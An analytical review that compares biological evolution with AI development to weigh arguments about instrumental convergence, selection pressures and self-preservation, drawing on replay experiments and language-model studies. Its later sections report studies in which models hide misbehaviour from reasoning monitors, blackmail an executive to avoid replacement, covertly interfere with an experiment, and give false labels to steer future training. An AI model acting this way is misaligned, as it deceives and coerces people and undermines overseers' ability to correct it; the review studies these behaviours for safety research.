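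A machine could also tend to stay in operation without having any goal that shutdown would frustrate. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that removing it would cause trouble. People will remove the first more often, so systems like the second will become more common. Whether this counts as self-preservation depends, as with trees, on the definition. In the narrow sense, self-preservation means planning to avoid shutdown, which requires a fairly sophisticated agent. In the broad sense, it means tending to persist, which requires only that some systems, such as an old payroll program, are harder to remove than others.

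The companion essay draws a practical lesson from trees. Someone who wanted to prevent them 425 million years ago could have patrolled the land and cut down every tall plant, but missing a single one would have defeated the effort. Preventing vascular tissue would have been more reliable. Developers could likewise remove one of the four conditions instead of waiting for signs of resistance in a machine, for example by limiting it to short tasks or denying it access to the computers that run it.

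Vascular tissue, however, is useful to short plants too, and several of the conditions for self-preservation are likewise useful to developers. For example, customers want systems that can carry out long projects. Boudry and Friederich describe a common expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. Self-preservation may therefore be hard to avoid even if we know what it depends on.

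### Foresight

Selection cannot favor a harmful mutation for the gains it would make possible later. In the three-mutation landscape with strong epistasis, a population at the fitness peak of 1.12 cannot cross the dip to 1.05 to reach the higher peak of 1.20. An agent that could see the whole landscape and treated fitness as its payoff in each period would cross, because one period at 1.05 and one at 1.20 add up to 2.25, compared with 2.24 for two periods at 1.12.

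Lineages can miss large gains that a planner would see. Eleven of the LTEE populations, for example, have not evolved the ability to grow on the citrate in their medium. If a behaviour whose benefits come late is rare in nature, that is only weak evidence about whether a machine that can plan would adopt it. In this respect, biological evidence probably understates how far capable agents would converge on useful means.

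But the training process that produces the machine does not plan, and no step of it takes account of what the finished system will want. A planner's final goal might therefore depend on accidents of training, even if its means are predictable from that goal. Evidence about contingency in evolution is still relevant to how the final goal arises.

Foresight can also lead an agent away from the goals on Bostrom's list. A machine might avoid hoarding computing power because it foresees that its developers would retrain it if they caught it. Plans can also be wrong, because a planner relies on its own predictions until it acts, whereas selection tests each variant in the real environment.

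Boudry and Friederich consider the foresight of AI developers the most important difference between AI development and evolution in nature. Engineers understand something about how a change will affect a system, so they can make large changes at once, as aircraft designers do when they apply aerodynamics. They also copy ideas from competitors. Most animals inherit their genes only from their parents, although bacteria often acquire genes from unrelated neighbours. Copying could make AI systems alike without convergence. If one company's training method tends to produce a certain goal and five others copy the method, the six similar results count as little more than one independent case.

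### Reproduction and reward

Animals that avoided danger usually left more descendants, so selection favoured avoidance directly, and we don't need a theory of instrumental goals to explain it. Developers, by contrast, can reward whatever they can measure. When they train a language model to answer questions, they change its weights according to the quality of its answers, and they need not consider how long any copy of it has been running.

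Boudry and Friederich report that optimists, among them Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, have argued that machines have no reason to develop a drive for dominance, because natural selection will not have shaped them. Supporters of instrumental convergence can reply that a machine with a long-term goal could infer that surviving would help it reach that goal. Boudry and Friederich set that reply aside as outside their subject. The reply may be correct, but the fact that many animals fear death is little evidence for it, because selection favoured that fear whatever else the animals pursued.

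*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution gave people many values besides having children. People who choose not to have children have "stayed loyal" to that whole mixture, it argues, even though they may seem to have abandoned the purpose for which evolution shaped them. The essay draws an encouraging lesson for AI from this. An AI trained only on something like human values would have fewer competing values, so its behaviour might carry over to new situations even more reliably than ours has.

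This depends heavily on training the AI on those values and nothing else. Hendrycks points out that people who try to reward a model for true answers actually reward answers they believe to be true. A model that knows more than they do would then score best by telling them what they expect to hear. Developers could also unintentionally reward acquiring resources, for example by scoring a system on business tasks in which successful companies accumulate money. The system might then come to value money for its own sake, much as selection gave animals an appetite for food.

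### Breeders and markets

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AI whatever developers intend. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some types leave more successors than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy those that do well.

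Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour what he calls selfish systems, which spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and a company that uses the first system may outcompete more scrupulous rivals. He expects systems to converge on being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off and gaining power.

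Hendrycks calls this "fitness convergence" in an appendix to his paper and contrasts it with instrumental convergence. The two can lead to different predictions. Bostrom argues that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has reason to gather resources without limit. Hendrycks thinks such a machine would do badly against rivals that lacked such a pointless obsession, so selection would tend to eliminate it. Selection can also favour giving up power, for example by spending resources on offspring.

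Boudry and Friederich reply with the counterexample of dogs. Dogs vary, resemble their parents and differ in how many puppies they have, so they meet Lewontin's three conditions. But people have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and owners often have aggressive dogs put down, so those dogs are likely to leave no descendants. The three conditions therefore do not by themselves predict selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

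On their account, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI systems currently meet this test. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. They add that a domesticated population can still be dangerous, because people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He thinks the difference between natural and artificial selection matters little in practice, because people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. A careful developer may select against selfishness in its own systems and then lose customers to a less careful one. He adds that once people depend on a system, it may be too late to replace it with a better-behaved one.

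Systems that are hard to remove can become more common even if nobody wants this and no system plans it. Suppose that half of all deployed systems are easy to remove and half are hard. Each year, companies remove 30 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, and fill the gaps with copies of the survivors. The hard ones make up 56 percent after one year and 78 percent after five. Now suppose that inspectors also find and retire some of the remaining hard ones. If they retire more than about 22 percent of these each year, the trend reverses, because $0.9 \times (1-0.22)$ is about 0.7, the survival rate of the easy ones. Hendrycks and his critics can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether inspectors would find enough of these systems and be willing to act.

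Boudry and Friederich cite history to support their optimism. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power also became safer. In both industries, customers or regulators penalized unsafe companies. They accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its builders understand it poorly, but reply that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Their example also shows the risk, since potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident.

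The comparison with flying leaves out a difference in who is harmed. An airline's passengers are the main victims of its crashes, so they have good reason to choose a safe airline. But a company that uses an AI system to deceive regulators or manipulate strangers may benefit from the harm, and its customers may never learn of it.

Breeders also need to be able to see the trait they are selecting against. Biting is easy to see in a dog, but an intelligent system might work out what its developers are looking for and hide it. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because a system would have a motive to hide selfishness only if it were already selfish. They are right that natural selection would not then explain where the selfishness came from, but the system would not need to start out selfish. Any long-term goal that its developers would remove could give it a reason to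 deceive them. This is Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich set aside. Their paper is a good reply to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument but does little to weaken Bostrom's.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model when selection would favour systems that help people. They find that depending on people is not enough, contrary to Samuel Butler's suggestion in 1863 that machines might treat us kindly because they would depend on us. If helpful systems make humanity richer, selfish systems share the benefits without giving anything up. Helpful systems therefore need some benefit that selfish ones don't get, and in the model they get it when systems are restored after a failure. Copies of one system can all fail together because they share software and hardware, and people may prefer to restore the copies that helped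 them.

Invented numbers show how this works. In a normal year, suppose that each helpful copy leaves one successor and each selfish copy leaves two. In one year out of five, a shared failure strikes. People restore every helpful copy but only a proportion $r$ of the selfish ones. If a proportion $f$ of the copies are helpful, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

$$g(f) = 0.8\ln(2-f) + 0.2\ln\big(f + r(1-f)\big).$$

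If people never restore selfish copies, growth is fastest when 40 percent of the copies are helpful. The best proportion falls as people restore more of the selfish copies, and it reaches zero when they restore a third of them. In this example, the result is the same whether people restore those copies by mistake or the copies restore themselves. Lo and Zhao's full model has similar thresholds, one for how accurately people must direct their help and another for how well systems can recover without it.

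Lo and Zhao also examine direct control, which is closer to breeding. When people judge systems imperfectly, weak penalties fail to discourage selfishness, and very strong ones make faking compliance or evading control more worthwhile. As an example of concealment, they cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalized models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning and found that the models learned to hide it. Real compliance does best only when penalties are intermediate, and it can erode once control ends.

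The model's results depend on its assumptions about costs and failures, but they support Boudry and Friederich's view of the present and Hendrycks's view of a possible future. Breeding can produce docile systems as long as people can recognize docility and the systems cannot reproduce without human help. Boudry and Friederich themselves agree that AI systems would be very dangerous if they escaped human control, as feral animals do, and competed to copy themselves.

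### Gathering resources

Some of the biological cases below come from Hendrycks or from Boudry and Friederich. The comparisons of machines with orchids, salmon and fast-mutating bacteria are looser, and none of these writers makes them.

Resource gathering has the best support in nature, because every organism must take in energy and materials. The amounts vary widely, though. An acorn contains enough food to support a seedling for weeks, while an orchid seed contains almost none and relies on a fungus to feed it. Hendrycks mentions that elephants evolve to be much smaller where there are no predators, and takes this as a case of selection favouring less individual power. (On islands, a shortage of food may also have favoured smaller elephants.)

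Organisms often gather more because their rivals do. A forest of two-metre trees would receive as much sunlight as a forest of thirty-metre trees, with far less wood. But a slightly taller tree would shade its neighbours, so selection favours height until the drawbacks of growing taller outweigh the benefits. The LTEE bacteria likewise use up their glucose every day, since any that a cell left behind would go to its competitors.

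Evolution gives us reason to expect most capable agents to seek some resources, but much less reason to expect them to gather resources without limit. Animals stop eating, and trees stop growing taller, when the drawbacks of continuing outweigh the benefits. Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition assumes that resources take almost no effort to obtain and that the agent has no serious rivals. Few organisms have been in that position for long.

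### Survival

Pacific salmon swim up rivers from the sea, spawn once and die. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why selection might favour this. A salmon that uses all its energy on one spawning lays 4,000 eggs. One that saves enough energy to return to the sea lays 3,000 and has a 10 percent chance of coming back to lay 3,000 more, for an average of 3,300. Saving energy would produce more eggs on average only if the chance of coming back were above one in three. Some Atlantic salmon survive and spawn again, so even close relatives can differ in this way.

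Social insects go further, since most workers never reproduce and many die defending the colony. Boudry and Friederich name these suicidal attacks, along with parents who risk their lives for their young, as well-understood exceptions to the instinct for self-preservation. The usual explanation is Hamilton's rule, which states that selection favours helping a relative when

$$rb > c.$$

Here $b$ is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, $c$ is the number the helper loses, and $r$ measures how closely they are related. If a worker gives up one offspring so that its full siblings, with $r = 0.5$, can have three more, it satisfies the rule because $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, which is greater than 1. A sterile worker has no offspring to lose, so a small benefit to the colony is enough. Hendrycks makes a similar point with the honeybee that dies after stinging, since its death helps preserve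 the genes it shares with its relatives.

These cases fit the idea that survival is a means to an end. Selection favours survival when it helps an organism leave descendants, but not when something else helps more. An agent with a goal should treat its own survival the same way, so we should not expect it to protect itself when doing something else would serve the goal better.

The cases also suggest that such an agent would protect what its goal depends on. A bee will give up its own life to defend the colony's queen. Bostrom's remark about copyable software implies that a machine with many copies might let people switch one off, but it might still resist an attempt to switch them all off. If so, a test in which a single copy accepts shutdown would be poor evidence of how the system would behave when its goal was at stake.

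### Keeping goals unchanged

Organisms do not have a written final goal to protect. The nearest biological counterpart to protecting one may be the accurate copying of DNA, which keeps descendants like their ancestors. Cells have elaborate machinery for correcting copying errors. *The LTEE's Changing Mutation Rates* estimates that the experiment's ancestor made about one single-letter error per 2,000 cell divisions, in a genome of about five million letters.

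The machinery for copying DNA accurately broke down in six of the twelve populations within 50,000 generations, typically raising the rate of single-letter mutations about 100-fold. We would not expect this if selection always favoured accurate copying. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) reports that the responsible mutations appeared at very different times, from within the first few thousand generations to almost generation 35,000. The latest appeared in the population that had already evolved the ability to use citrate.

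The change was probably not useful in itself. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and the LTEE team estimates that the higher mutation rate reduces fitness by about 1 percent. But a cell that mutates 100 times as often is also 100 times as likely to produce the next beneficial mutation. Because the bacteria do not exchange genes, the faulty repair gene spreads along with any beneficial mutation that arises in the same cell.

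Suppose that 0.05 percent of cells have a faulty repair gene. They then have about a 5 percent chance of producing the next mutation to take over the population. The chance that this happens at least once in 14 such takeovers is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51.$$

The faulty cells are hard to displace once they are common. When they make up 1 percent of the population, they have about an even chance of producing the next winner. At 50 percent, the odds are 100 to 1 in their favour.

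Maddamsetti and Grant found that the observed mutation rate later fell in three of the six populations, and that in one of these the repair gene returned to its working form. Wielgoss (2012), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, examined another population in which one mutation had raised the rate about 150-fold and later ones cut it by 40 to 60 percent. By then the population had less to gain from new mutations, so the harm some of them caused mattered more.

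Mutation rates have also declined in other populations under steadier conditions. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that *E. coli* adapting to ethanol quickly evolved lower mutation rates when researchers stopped raising the dose. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, small self-copying programs began with an average of between two and seven mutations per copy and evolved to copy themselves more accurately.

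Evolution can therefore favour lineages that change quickly while there is much to gain, and later favour those that copy themselves more faithfully. Hendrycks argues that if an agent's offspring were exact copies, they would share every weakness, so a rival that found one weakness could destroy them all. If AI systems competed as he expects, those that kept their goals unchanged might lose to those that did not.

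Fast-mutating bacteria are only loosely comparable to agents whose goals change. Mutations alter a bacterium's genes without changing any goal, and selection still favors the descendants that grow best. Bostrom's argument concerns an agent that can foresee what a successor with different goals would do. Selection involves no foresight, so the bacteria neither support his argument nor refute it. They do show that a lineage can persist for thousands of generations without keeping its makeup fixed.

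### Intelligence and technology

Kulveit and Hadshar include intelligence among the traits whose convergence might be informative about AI. Apes, crows, dolphins and octopuses can all solve new problems, and their last common ancestor probably had only a very simple nervous system. This kind of intelligence has therefore evolved several times. Most organisms live without it, partly because brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest.

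For machines, this supports a limited version of Bostrom's claim. Better thinking is useful to an agent if its problems are varied enough to justify the resources it uses. It would be wasted on an agent that does the same simple thing every day, which may be why plants such as oaks did not evolve brains.

Several animals make simple tools, but only the human lineage has developed advanced technology. We can learn more from this single case by asking what technology depends on, which may be an unusual combination of hands, language, long lives and teaching. Octopuses are clever and have eight flexible arms, but most live alone and die soon after breeding, so they cannot teach their young. Dolphins live long, social lives, but they have no hands and cannot make fire underwater.

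AI systems do not have to repeat that history, because their developers train them on what people have already written. A language model can describe how to build a steam engine even though no earlier model invented one. The rarity of technology in nature is therefore poor evidence that machines would not seek it.

Agreement between language models is harder to interpret because they learn from much of the same human writing. If many of them show a preference for better technology or against being switched off, they may have learned it from those texts. The similarity would then be closer to homology than to convergence, like the backbone that sharks and dolphins inherited from a common ancestor.

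## Replay tests on neural networks and language models

LTEE researchers can thaw an old sample and let it evolve again, but they cannot make the same mutations occur in the same cells. Programmers can repeat the random events in a neural network's training. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, and the computer generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, data and software, a small network will normally end with exactly the same weights. A researcher can therefore change one seed, keep everything else the same and see how much the result changes.

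*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers know a network's design, data, objective and update rule, and can record every weight during training. Researchers can also save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights partway through training, and restart from it with different data. The main obstacle is cost. A developer is unlikely to pay for a hundred training runs of a large language model just to see how much the results vary, so the cleanest replays use very small systems.

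### Restarts from saved states

In evolutionary computing, programs mutate and compete to solve a problem. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, brought the kind of restart that Blount used on the citrate-using bacteria to this field. They evolved 1,000 populations of 500 small programs each for 200 generations to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three populations produced a perfect program, and 529 got stuck with a best program that passed 75 percent of the training cases.

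Ferguson and Lalejini used the original seeds to rerun the three successful populations exactly, this time saving every generation. From each saved generation up to the solution, they started 100 runs with new seeds. The share that succeeded measures how likely a solution had become by that point.

In one population, this share jumped from 1 percent to 40 percent in a single generation while the best program's score stayed at 75 percent. A perfect program appeared 36 generations later. In the second population, the share jumped from 5 to 62 percent as the best score rose from 75 to 76 percent. In the third, the best score rose well past 75 percent, but the chance of success did not increase and at times fell substantially.

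A population's score was therefore a poor guide to what it was about to achieve. The researchers also could not always find the cause of a jump. In the first population, no mutation occurred in the dominant lineage at the crucial generation, so the decisive change may have been elsewhere in the population. Three populations are too few to show which pattern is typical. The same method would work on a neural network's checkpoints, and could show when a later behaviour became likely even if test scores gave no sign of it.

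### Same accuracy, different insides

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether small networks keep traces of their early training. Each pair of networks began with identical weights. One learned to recognize the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. The design resembles that of the maltose experiment.

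A network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, its representation of that image. Mutlu compared these representations with a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It is high when images that one network represents as similar are also similar in the other. A value of 1 means a perfect match, apart from rotation and overall scale. The history score averages CKA over two layers and subtracts the result from 1:

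$$H = 1 - \frac{\text{CKA}_1 + \text{CKA}_2}{2}.$$

Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97 percent accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 shared updates, but their representations still differed.

| Stage of shared training | Pairs | Average history score |
|---|---|---|
| When accuracy first matched | 16 | 0.139 |
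| After 10,000 updates | 20 | 0.153 |
| After 50,000 updates | 5 | 0.190 |

The last row comes from a separate run of five pairs, whose score had been 0.153 at 10,000 updates. The increase could be chance ($p = 0.06$ on the usual test), but there was no sign that the difference was fading. The difference also appeared when both early tasks used all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were upright or turned on their side. All five pairs in that comparison matched in accuracy, and their average history score was 0.162.

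The two networks had kept much the same information about the digits. Mutlu froze them and trained a simple new classifier on each network's representations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers' accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points, so history slightly affected how easily a new classifier could use the information.

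The two networks in a pair also behaved less alike than their accuracy suggests. After 10,000 updates, they gave different answers for 2.7 percent of images, although each misread only about 1.5 percent, so they must have made mostly different mistakes. As with fitness in the microbe experiments, we can learn little from accuracy about how a network reaches its answers.

Each network had about 420,000 weights, compared with billions in a large language model, and reading clean handwritten digits is one of the easiest tasks in the field. The experiment also lacks a control for chance. Travisano and colleagues could subtract the spread among replicates with the same history, but Mutlu had no pairs of networks that learned the digits in the same order and differed only in how the images were shuffled. Such pairs might have ended almost as far apart as networks that learned the digits in different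 orders. The results show that early differences can persist, but not how much of the difference depended on task order.

The persistence may depend partly on how the network's units handle negative inputs. In Mutlu's standard networks, a unit that receives a negative input outputs zero and passes back no signal for learning. When Mutlu let a weak signal through, the history score after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115. The score fell in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to establish the cause.

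### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks should become more alike as they become more capable. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) quotes their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different objectives and data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Cifuentes summarizes three proposed reasons: training favours simple solutions, larger networks can express more solutions and so have more in common, and few representations work well for many tasks at once. The last reason resembles McGhee's argument about fast swimmers.

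Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which similarity measurements can make larger networks look more alike than they are. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and when the lists are long relative to the number of test inputs, measures such as CKA show similarity even between unrelated representations. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the best match for the larger pair will tend to be higher by chance alone.

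Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired each input's representation in one network with a random input's representation in the other and measured the similarity. They repeated this many times and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. Berger and colleagues had needed a similar baseline to recognize convergence in proteins.

After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still agreed on neighbours, meaning which inputs are closest to which, but not on the distances between them. Chance has little effect on this measure. For the $k$ nearest neighbours among $n$ inputs, the expected overlap between unrelated networks is

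$$\frac{k}{n-1},$$

or about 1 percent for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. The agreement held even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. That is some of the best evidence for real convergence, because shared training text cannot easily explain it.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports somewhat broader agreement. In its tests, convergence extended to the links that connect a whole set of inputs, but weakened as the comparison required closer agreement on distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute such conflicting results to some tests being stricter than others. They argue that the original hypothesis requires very strict agreement, while its evidence comes from overlap among neighbours, which is much easier to satisfy. Biologists face the same problem when populations match in fitness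 but not in their mutations.

Some of the similarity between language models exists before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 questions to 14 language models and to untrained versions with random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer, the basic design that all these models share, and that training makes the models less similar.

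Their CKA figures may be inflated, because these models represent each question with more numbers than there were questions. This affects the neighbour measure much less, because five neighbours among 800 questions would overlap by chance less than 1 percent of the time. If the result is right, much of the similarity is closer to homology than to convergence, because the models inherited it with their design.

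The trained models were alike mostly in how they processed the question. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could detect whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. The models were also more alike on questions that most of them failed (0.897) than on questions that most of them solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where they were more alike on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

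Theory does not guarantee convergence either. Cifuentes studied mathematical models of an agent's beliefs about how the world responds to its actions. In one restricted class, any two models that make nearly the same predictions must also have nearly the same structure, once both are as small as possible. In a more general class, models can make the same predictions but have very different structures.

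Even if networks' representations converged strongly, we could infer little about their goals. Two chess players may see a position the same way while one tries to win and the other to lose.

### Selection among language-model agents

None of these networks competed with one another, although competition is central to Hendrycks's dispute with Boudry and Friederich. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let populations of 20 agents compete at arithmetic problems that required combining products of five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

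Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid one unit for each token, a fragment of text such as a word or part of a word. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was the language model's rewrite of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory, so they could not plan to make money.

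In a third condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors, with no payments. This control shows the effect of rewriting without selection. If the language model tends to make prompts longer or more careful when it rewrites them, the population will change even when no agent has an advantage. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
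|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Rewriting alone seemed to make the work longer and more accurate, although neither change was statistically significant with ten runs. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared the final results in each market with those in the control. Selection accounted for both changes in accuracy and for the fall in tokens. It did not clearly account for the rise in tokens in the market with fines, because the final count there, 443, was not significantly higher than the control's 383.

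The two markets were almost equally harsh at first. With 37 percent accuracy, an average agent in the first market lost $0.63 \times 500 - 100 = 215$ units a round, and one in the second lost $309 - 100 = 209$. By the end, agents in the first market were making about 70 units a round, while those in the second were still losing about 60, so the second population was probably still under pressure to shorten its answers.

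Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there rewarded or punished it. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, with a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents. Selection for short answers removed the working and lowered accuracy as a side effect, much as breeding left turkeys unable to fly. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator".

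The outcome was highly repeatable. Every run with token charges ended with lower accuracy and fewer tokens than every run with fines. In eight of the ten runs with charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder. But the same language model answered the questions and rewrote the prompts in every run, so another model might have evolved differently.

The experiment supports Hendrycks's claim in the earlier dispute that selection can produce harmful behaviour that nobody intended and no agent planned. But the market with fines produced accurate agents, which supports Boudry and Friederich's point that the result depends on what people select for. The experiment provides no evidence about seeking money as an instrumental goal, because the agents did not know they had money.

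### Values across models

The most direct way to test whether training repeatedly produces the same goals would be to train one large model many times with different random seeds. Researchers have mostly compared finished models instead, which differ in size, data and training at once.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The predicted chance that a model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

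$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 percent of the time.

More capable models had more similar utilities, including across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text is a major cause. Some of the increase in similarity may come from clearer measurement, since larger models also answered more consistently. Suppose that the true preferences of any two models correlate at 0.9. If noise makes up half of the variation in small models' measured utilities, the measured correlation between two small models will be 0.45. If noise makes up 5 percent of the variation in large models, the measured correlation between two of them will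 be about 0.86. Models would then seem to converge as they grew, even though their true preferences were equally similar at every size.

The study also measured preferences related to Bostrom's list. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, but this preference was no stronger in more capable models. Coercive power became less attractive as capability increased, although a few capable models were exceptions. This is not the pattern we would expect if more capable agents generally wanted more power of any kind.

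Larger models were, however, more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as Bostrom's argument about keeping goals unchanged would predict. Noise may again explain part of the trend, because inconsistent answers from small models would hide any such aversion. All these results come from choices between written descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues caution that the results do not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

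### Self-preserving behaviour across developers

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports a 2025 experiment in which researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. They told each model to promote American interests. The model then learned that the company was changing direction and would soon replace it with a system that had opposing goals. It also learned something compromising about an executive, which it could use as blackmail to try to prevent the replacement. The researchers designed the situation so that harmless options seemed unlikely to work. The table shows how often the models resorted to blackmail.

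| Developer | Models tested | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 95% to 96% |
| Anthropic | 7 | 10% to 96% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 15% to 80% |
| xAI | 1 | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 79% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 9% |
| Meta | 1 | About 0% |

All 16 models had the same assigned goal and faced the same threat, so they all had the same instrumental reason to resist. How often they acted on it varied widely, even among models from the same company. This supports Gallow's and Thorstad's objection that we cannot predict whether an agent will do something just from its having a reason to do it. But the results are not reassuring, because most of the models resorted to blackmail in most runs.

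Another part of the experiment fits Bostrom's argument less well. Some models with no special goal misbehaved when they faced replacement by a better version with the same priorities. An agent that cared only about the company's goals should have welcomed such a replacement. These models may have given some weight to their own survival or followed a pattern from stories about threatened machines. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

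Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found similarly wide differences among newer models. In one fictional scenario, an AI company went ahead with an experiment despite its research agent's objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference in one run, and the other ten models never did so in their combined 200 runs. Kimi and those ten models each interfered openly in 2 to 13 of 20 runs.

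They also asked models to label whether another model had followed an instruction. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, and they warned the models that a truthful label would help train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the false label in 62 to 86 percent of trials, compared with 1 to 14 percent for four models from other developers. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74 to 3 percent when a truthful label would no longer have this effect and a false one would discourage compliance. This looks like an attempt to preserve certain values in later models, which is close to one of Bostrom's five goals.

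Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models. In the labelling test, the refusing model was always a Claude model, acting on values that other Claude models would probably share. Twenty runs are also too few to measure a rate precisely. A model that never does something in 20 runs could still do it up to about 16 percent of the time, using the researchers' method for error bars.

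Developers can change these tendencies. Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has made substantial progress against misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests, partly through the work described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Better results on known tests may not carry over fully to new situations, and models still failed in other ways in the summer 2026 scenarios. Even so, the improvement is evidence that training affects both how capable a model is and how often it acts to protect itself.

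### Shared descent among language models

Models from different companies may behave alike partly because they share training text, including decades of fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation. Even a developer that avoids this will collect some machine-written text from the web. A preference could therefore spread from one company's model to another's without arising independently in each.

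A comparison can include far more models than independent cases. Usama and Chang's 14 models make 91 pairs but come from eight families. Four are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Nvidia's Nemotron belongs to the same family as Meta's Llama. Even the eight families share a basic design and probably much of their training text.

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, reports that when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probabilities of 568 events, their errors correlated at 0.77. Spiro attributes this partly to human biases in the training text, because the models erred on the same kinds of topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone gives all forecasters an error in the same direction.

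Whatever the cause, errors this similar make extra models much less informative. If the errors of $n$ forecasters are equally large and every pair correlates at $r$, their average is only as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent forecasters. With $r = 0.77$, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 1.3. Ten companies' models with the same preference could likewise amount to little more than one observation.

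To separate convergence from homology in language models, researchers can examine base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants or agents. If base models already tend to write as though shutdown should be resisted, later models probably inherited the tendency from the training text. Convergence is more plausible if the tendency appears only after separate companies train their models on long tasks with different rewards.

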